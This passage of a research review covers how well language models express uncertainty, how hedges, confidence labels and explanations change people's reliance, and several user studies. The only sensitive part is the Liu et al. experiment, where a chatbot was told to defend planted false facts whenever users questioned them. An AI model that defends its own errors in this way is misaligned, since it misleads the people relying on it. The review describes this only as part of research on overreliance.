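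Grouping answers by meaning takes some judgement. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. A more serious limitation is that agreement measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, giving an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

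The method can at least show readers which claims to check. In one test, a model split 21 short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Claims with inconsistent answers were more likely to be false, and checking for inconsistency worked better than asking the model about each claim directly. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an answer with ten claims needs at least 30 further answers, plus the work of splitting the text into claims and comparing the answers.

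### How well calibrated are current models?

Language models tend to be overconfident, though less so than their reputation suggests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that their stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

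To vary difficulty without changing the topic, the researchers asked models to guess how long someone of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the correct probability from official life tables. On average, the models gave their guesses a 34.2% chance of falling within one year, but the true chance was only 9.6%. Across all ranges, models built to reason step by step did much better than ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% for a true probability of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence for a true probability of 52.8%.

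The study included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer ones have since replaced. *ConfidenceBench* tests 15 somewhat more recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models.

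These scores combine calibration, accuracy and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared the models with only one volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison doesn't show how well people in general would do.

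Even in very capable models, good accuracy doesn't guarantee useful confidence estimates. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the harder "buried" condition.

In the buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of the 123 answers in the paper's table, and about 22 of those 118 were wrong. Four of the five answers below 90% were also wrong. A user who checked only those five would have found 4 of about 26 errors. Lowering every score by 16 points would make average confidence match accuracy, but it wouldn't help the user find the other 22 errors.

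But scores can carry some information even on extremely hard questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to be able to solve, and estimate its chance of success on each. The researchers removed 13 problems after an audit and had the model attempt the remaining 87. Its estimates predicted which problems it would solve clearly better than guessing, but were far from reliable (AUROC 0.714).

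### Does training on human preferences make models surer?

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions, often by showing it good answers, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, and rewarding it for solving problems with checkable solutions. Several studies find that this later training makes models more confident than their accuracy justifies.

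*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should make base models calibrated. Suppose a base model gave the same answer in 70% of its attempts at some questions but was right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by giving that answer less often, so training should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up with each answer. In the paper's experiments, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step, as the theory predicts, because the answer then depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. Instruction training with reinforcement learning also removed the calibration.

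*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The total increase in calibration error ranged from about 5 points for the largest Llama model to 36 for the smallest Gemma model.

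Part of the problem seems to be that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Researchers showed models identical answers, labeled as written by either the model or the user. When the answer was labeled as the model's, the confidence it stated as a percentage was 18 points higher on average, and the confidence it expressed in words was 27 points higher. Labeling the answer as the user's also reduced calibration error, so someone who wants a second opinion from a chatbot could paste the answer into a new message as if they had written it.

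These comparisons don't show which part of the training is responsible. Huang and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter Llama model through each stage of training, again counting an answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 95%. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
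|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After learning from example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for checkable solutions | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common. Part of that increase came from the model giving about four times as many confident answers, and the chance that a confident answer was wrong tripled. That is still serious, because answers above a 95% confidence threshold should be wrong less than 5% of the time.

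The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for what appears to be the same base model on the same questions. But the direction of the effect matches the other studies. Preferences seem to be only part of the explanation, because the table shows that confident errors also rose in the stages before and after preference training.

Preference training could plausibly make models overconfident through the reward it uses. Developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its ratings as the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that these reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Rewarding correctness can also cause overconfidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*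 (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on getting the right answer, and less so when it also penalised misplaced confidence. The tests developers use to compare models add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better by guessing.

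The evidence is less clear on whether later training also makes agreement between answers useless as a warning. Huang and colleagues found that 68.4% of confident errors recurred in repeated samples, and that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in trained ones, barely better than guessing. But Farquhar and colleagues got 0.790 with models that had also been instruction-trained. Huang and colleagues seem to have focused on answers with very high token probabilities, and they sampled with less randomness. Both choices make repeated answers more alike. Checking agreement may therefore still catch many ordinary errors while missing most of the confident ones.

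### Measuring overreliance when there is no option to match

In the meal experiment, a computer could detect overreliance by checking whether someone removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested. Free text has no single choice to check in this way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and checked whether they appeared in people's finished work. They also recorded how people worked, to see whether overreliance shows in their behavior before they finish.

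The 77 participants, recruited at two universities, used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt.

| Task | Planted errors | Measure of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much further from the experts' ranking people were with the chatbot than without it |
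| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

The researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them. This kept the advice similar for everyone, but people couldn't expose an error just by asking the chatbot to check.

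None of the measures records underreliance, and each has other weaknesses. For the ranking task, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest became 1. If the chatbot's effect ranged from 10 points better to 40 points worse, someone it didn't affect would score (0 + 10) ÷ 50 = 0.2. The score therefore shows where a person stands in this group, not how often they accepted bad advice. In the other tasks, people could avoid an error they hadn't noticed by leaving out that part of the article or never asking about that museum.

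A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar sequences. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their checks for consistency, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
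- In the summary and trip tasks, people with low overreliance spent time reading the task at the start.
- In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- When summarising, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, whereas people with low overreliance changed particular words and phrases.
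- In the ranking task, nine people with high overreliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot, but still accepted its answer. One of them wrote that "it convinced me".

The last pattern matters most for remedies that try to make people think. These nine people apparently stopped and doubted the advice, but they raised their doubts with the AI that had made the error, and it had instructions to defend that error. Making them pause would probably not have helped unless they were also directed to another source.

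The other patterns are easier to explain away. Pasting whole paragraphs from a chatbot with planted errors puts more of those errors in the final text, so the behaviour and the measure partly overlap. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the time limit may have made people copy quickly, and that low motivation or little experience could produce the same behaviour. The study gave each window the score for the whole task, so it can't show that people were overrelying at that moment. The researchers consider their data insufficient for a model that predicts overreliance. For now, these patterns are better used to decide what to test next than when to interrupt someone.

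### How different are the experiments really?

The break with earlier research is arguably smaller than all this suggests. Many experiments with language models show people a prepared answer to a question with a known solution. Shaw and Nave's chatbot answered reasoning puzzles, and participants in a study by Si and colleagues, described by Passi and colleagues, judged whether claims were true. The advice in such experiments amounts to "yes" or "no" with some text attached. Researchers can count how often people follow wrong answers, ask participants for a first answer and attach a single score, just as they did with classifiers. Even the ranking task used by Liu and colleagues had an expert solution.

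Nakkiran and colleagues define a function that sorts every possible text into one of a fixed number of answers. This turns the language model into a classifier, so the usual definition of calibration applies unchanged. The biography experiment does something similar for longer texts by turning each claim into a separate question.

Some of the findings from studies of classifiers probably also hold for short factual questions, because people's reasons for not checking an answer, such as the effort it takes and a general belief that the AI is good, don't depend on how the AI produced it.

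But the similarity partly comes from how researchers choose their tasks. They prefer questions with one right answer because those are easy to score, and much of the evidence on calibration also comes from multiple-choice tests. People who ask a chatbot to plan a trip or draft a report first have to notice which of its sentences are claims that could be wrong. Participants who are shown one claim and asked whether it is true don't have to do this. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI works differently in creation tasks than in decision tasks, so results about short answers may not hold for longer work.

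## Do people rely less on a language model that says it is unsure?

The simplest way for a language model to warn readers about a doubtful answer is to start it with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In experiments, people rely somewhat less on answers that begin this way. Whether they also make better decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether they have another way to find the right answer. More elaborate signs of uncertainty have worked less well, and in one experiment colouring the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often.

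### An early test with medical questions

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Participants could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers, with links to sources, that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in Bing and lightly edited. Half of these answers were wrong. The researchers excluded 252 of 656 responses for failing quality checks, which left 404 participants.

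One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). They left the rest of each answer unchanged. They chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong.

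| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People in the group without AI never saw its answers but still agreed with them 58.4% of the time. Seeing the answers raised agreement by 22.5 percentage points. Adding first-person hedges to half of the answers removed about a quarter of that increase and made people significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly.

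Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but their comparison of the two hedged groups gives this limited support. The groups differed significantly only in how much they wanted to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal hedges seem to have reduced agreement more than first-person ones did. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it was 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that was not significant.

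Perhaps first-person hedges make people warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones make them doubt only the answer at hand. The participants' comments fit this explanation: when asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the AI had found conflicting information.

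### What hedges did to right and wrong answers

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong. Each question had only two options, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges gave its wrong answers 67.0% of the time. People without an AI gave the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time, so the wrong advice accounts for roughly half of the errors.

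The figures for hedged and unhedged answers can be turned into rates of overreliance and underreliance:

| | Overreliance, unhedged | Overreliance, hedged | Underreliance, unhedged | Underreliance, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 56.4% | 48.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.2% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

First-person hedges lowered overreliance by 8.4 points and raised underreliance by 3.0. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, adding such hedges at random would improve users' accuracy only if the AI was right less than 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, which lowered overreliance by 15.2 points and raised underreliance by 11.7, the limit is about 57%. These are rough estimates, but they show how much the benefit in this experiment depended on the AI being wrong half the time.

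The same problem affects the finding that people did best without any AI. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, they were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% without it. If the AI had been right on 90% of the questions, people would, at these rates, have been correct 83% of the time with it and 77% without it.

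Hedges seem to have helped partly by sending people to other sources. In the first-person group, 34.1% said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search when the AI's answer was hedged, compared with 23.0% when it wasn't. These self-reports may not be accurate. Participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for about two thirds of the questions but clicked on a link for only about a third, though some may have read just the titles.

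Most participants took a hedge as a reason for caution. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had failed to find or understand a clear answer. A few thought its makers wanted it to seem more human or to avoid liability, and someone who takes a hedge for a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer.

### Which phrases people act on

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested many more opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. They recorded how often people relied on an answer after each phrase, without using real answers from a language model.

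| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each is based on only 25 judgements. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" amounts to four judgements and probably means little. The gap between the doubtful and the confident phrases is far too large to be due to chance.

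The effect in the trivia task is also far larger than the effect in the medical experiment, where people still gave the AI's answer more than 70% of the time when it was hedged. The two percentages measure different things, since the medical participants would often have chosen the same answer unaided. But the trivia participants also had almost nothing to go on except the phrase. The medical participants saw a hedge followed by a fluent paragraph with links, and the paragraph may have restored much of the confidence the hedge had removed.

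Zhou and colleagues are mainly concerned that language models rarely express uncertainty. If people accept nearly everything a model states firmly, they will also accept the mistakes it states firmly. Kim and colleagues cite a further problem from earlier studies, in which models did write phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure", but these phrases matched the models' accuracy poorly.

The hedges models do use may also be too strong for many answers. In the text Zhou and colleagues collected from chat models, the most common expressions of doubt included "I'm not sure" (2,338 times) and "I'm not entirely sure" (748 times). These phrases led people to reject almost every answer when they were followed by "maybe it's". Rejecting an answer makes sense if it is probably wrong, but an answer with a 60% chance of being right may still be the best one available. A model that switches between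 "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure, maybe" gives readers no good way to recognise such cases.

### How a confident paragraph misleads its readers

Developers can often estimate from a model's token probabilities how likely its answer is to be right, but users usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost this way. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or to trivia questions.

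The researchers then compared these judgements with the model's own probabilities. The figures below are AUROC values, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and task | Model's probabilities | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's probabilities separated them fairly well. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimation. To get a wide range of confidence levels, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set. Someone who judged it by its performance on ordinary questions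 would have overestimated its accuracy on these. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied their length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. People's confidence closely followed the wording but also rose with length, so a long answer can sound more certain than a short one that begins with the same hedge. Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation).

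Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its reasoning worse. In one question, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both carts then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who checked this reason might have rejected a right answer. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the opening phrase.

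Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched a model's confidence. They set two cut-offs that divided the models' probabilities into low, medium and high, and kept only the judgements where the wording matched the level. In this selected data, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

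People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to choose a better answer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. Training on human preferences may reward long and convincing explanations, and a model that has written an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

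### Marking the answer, each step or each word

A hedge at the start applies to the whole answer, although the error may be in a single claim. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more specific hedges help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, modelled on those of Kim and colleagues, along with answers from GPT-4o mini. The answers were again wrong half the time. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a search panel next to it.

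Each of the four groups had 48 people. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, which was darker for words with lower token probabilities. Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the group that saw no sign of uncertainty.

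| | None shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking each word made people agree with the AI more often, although such marks are meant to reduce agreement. According to the paper's text, agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The paper's table gives somewhat different figures but also shows a rise in both cases. Accuracy didn't change because the AI was right exactly half the time, so the extra agreement did as much harm as good.

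The red marks may have reassured people about the unmarked words. Token probabilities also depend on phrasing, so the marks may have fallen on harmless words and missed an error to which the model gave a high probability. Some participants found the colours useful for deciding what to check, while others called them visual noise. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the difference only just reached significance and the researchers tested many outcomes in small groups.

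People consulted outside sources less often when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no sign of uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside evidence.

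Accuracy stayed about the same, so the diagram may just have saved people some useless searching. But GPT-4o mini generated both the arguments and their percentages, so one error in the model could affect all of them, and comparing them with each other doesn't replace checking another source. Searching less would probably reduce accuracy more on questions that a quick search can answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused these effects. The displays also looked different and used different methods of estimating uncertainty, and the diagram contained arguments that people in the other groups didn't see. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that each level of detail needs its own method and display in practice. The experiment therefore fairly compares three possible products, but it doesn't show which feature of each product mattered.

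### What does "85% confident" mean?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and a much larger experiment to study how people interpret such signs. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot.

They first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

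People expect different numbers of errors depending on how they interpret a confidence percentage. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and is labelled "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that every claim is correct, most such answers contain no errors. If it is the share of claims that are correct, a typical answer contains one or two errors. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked everything expects no errors at all. A percentage can therefore be perfectly calibrated under one interpretation and still mislead people who use another.

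In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. Some people saw no indicator, and others saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

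People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence indicator. This difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it is almost exactly the same as the difference between ratings of right and wrong answers (also 3.77 and 3.62). The indicators showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so an uninformative label affected people's judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did.

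The type of indicator mattered little. Simple confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. These differences disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, where trust was lower overall, but their analysis of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

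Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Overall, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better to err on the side of low confidence, because people punish confident mistakes. The fall may have been larger partly because people who saw high confidence trusted the chatbot more to begin with.

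These ratings don't measure reliance. Participants saw a single screenshot and didn't have to decide anything, so they had little reason to look closely at the indicator. Someone about to water a plant or take a drug might pay more attention to a low-confidence label, or might follow the answer anyway because they have no other.

### Why the results differ

The 2024 and 2026 medical experiments used similar questions, but a hedge in words lowered agreement with the AI in 2024, while a percentage for the whole answer hardly changed it in 2026. The position of the warning may be one reason. The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so people had to read it to find out what the AI recommended, but they could ignore the percentage bar, which was separate from the text. The hedge was also easier to understand. Some people who saw percentages complained that they didn't know where the numbers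 came from.

The participants differed too. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people with university degrees who had used language models before. Even without any sign of uncertainty, these participants agreed with the AI only 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the earlier experiment. Many said they checked answers because they knew from experience that chatbots make mistakes. A warning can't add much for someone who is already sceptical. Kim and colleagues point out that hedges may also work differently outside the United States or in languages other than English.

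Hedges can improve people's accuracy even when they don't appear mainly on wrong answers. The random hedges in the study by Kim and colleagues did so, while those in the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues did not, although they were well matched to whether the answers were right. The difference is probably due to what people could do after reading the hedge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, they could search the internet, and those who relied almost entirely on their own searches were right 74% of the time. The AI was right only half the time, so even a randomly placed hedge was useful if it moved people to their own search. In the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, people had little to rely on except their own knowledge of subjects they hadn't studied.

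The 2026 experiment also gave people a search panel, but no expression of uncertainty made them use it more. Searching may also have been less effective in that experiment. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. As with a classifier's confidence score, doubt helps only if the person has a better alternative to the AI's answer.

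More precise marks could make checking easier by showing people where to look, but the evidence is mixed. The word-level colours failed in the medical experiment. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

### Hedging too often and not at all

If a model never hedges, people have to judge its answers by how they sound, which they do badly. Hedging every answer gives them no more information, because the same phrase appears on right and wrong answers. Most chatbots already display a general notice that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers despite it.

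The effects that Kim and colleagues found for first-person hedges allow a rough comparison. Suppose that an AI is right with probability p, and that hedges appear on a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. The change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is

(1 − p) × w × 8.4 − p × r × 3.0

The table compares three ways of hedging with not hedging at all.

| AI's accuracy | Hedge every answer | Hedge 70% of wrong and 20% of right answers | Hedge only wrong answers |
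|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| 75% | −0.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| 90% | −1.9 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

When an AI is right half the time, hedging every answer works about as well as a fairly good system that hedges selectively. When it is right 90% of the time, hedging every answer does harm, and even the selective system doesn't help. The impersonal hedges had stronger effects on both right and wrong answers, so they would help more if they appeared only on errors (1.5 points at 90% accuracy) and do much more harm if they appeared on every answer (9.0 points).

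The estimate for constant hedging assumes that people would respond as they did over eight questions, when only half of the answers were hedged. They would more likely stop noticing a phrase that appears every time, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. They might also stop using the system, since first-person hedges on only half of the answers made people less willing to use it. One participant complained that it was too non-committal to trust.

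If a model hedges only some of its answers, people may take the others as guaranteed. The medical experiment found little sign of this. People who saw impersonal hedges on other answers overrelied on unhedged ones about as often as people who never saw a hedge (67.2% and 67.0%), and those who saw first-person hedges did so less often (56.4%). But the groups that saw hedges saw them on half of the answers. If hedges were rare, people might find unhedged answers more reassuring or forget that the AI can be unsure.

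The table also weights every mistake equally. In the screenshots Warren and colleagues used, one wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day, while another was a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. For questions about doses, it can be worth hedging many right answers to catch one wrong one, provided people respond to the hedge by asking a pharmacist.

Better uncertainty estimates alone would prevent few errors if people kept responding so weakly to hedges. If an AI were right 90% of the time and never hedged, people would follow about 5.6 wrong answers in every 100, based on the 56.4% rate above. If it hedged exactly the ten wrong answers, people would still follow 4.8 of them despite reading "I'm not sure", only 0.8 fewer. Telling people which claim is doubtful and where to check it might prevent more errors. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues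 suggested something similar, a chatbot that puts the uncertain parts in bold and asks the reader to fact-check them.

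## Do a language model's explanations and sources help people catch its errors?

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and many chatbots add links to web pages. Either could help readers find errors. In most experiments, reasons have made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to good sources have helped people reject wrong answers, but most people don't open the links.

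A language model's explanations can mislead people because they are as fluent as its answers and can be convincing even when the answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to argue for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. It wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third. When asked to argue against the claim, it correctly put him fifth. Someone who read only the first argument would have seen no sign of the error.

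### Fact-checking with ChatGPT in 2023

Si and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people check facts. They gave 80 online participants 20 claims each, which other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were true. One group saw only the claims, and the other four also saw one of the following:

- ten passages from Wikipedia
- an explanation by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), including its verdict
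- both the passages and the explanation
- two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false

ChatGPT had the same passages and judged the claims correctly 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged them correctly.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
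| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people were less accurate with its explanation than with no help. By these figures, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27).

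No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the reasons and how much from the verdict itself. Explanations for both sides came with no overall verdict, which may be why they reduced the harm. But they also made people less accurate on questions where ChatGPT's verdict was right, and would be better overall than a one-sided explanation only if the model were right less than 60% of the time (21 ÷ 35).

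People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about where a man died was false, then gave facts that supported the claim.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an answer affect whether people rely on it. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering three questions each with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the correct answers people accepted.

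Questioning ChatGPT further rarely helped people correct their answers. In a second round, the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. People changed their final answer on only three of 47 questions. All three changes were improvements, but in two of them ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. People's confidence rose on 19 questions and fell on eight, so the extra conversation mostly made them more confident in the same answer.

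Checking sources worked better. When ChatGPT was wrong and people checked its sources, they seem to have found the right answer seven times and accepted the error four times. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after looking at a source.

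Contradictions also made people suspicious. For example, one ChatGPT answer contained the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice.

### Separating explanations from links

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta advised them and was right on half of the questions. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. People could open the links but weren't allowed to search the web.

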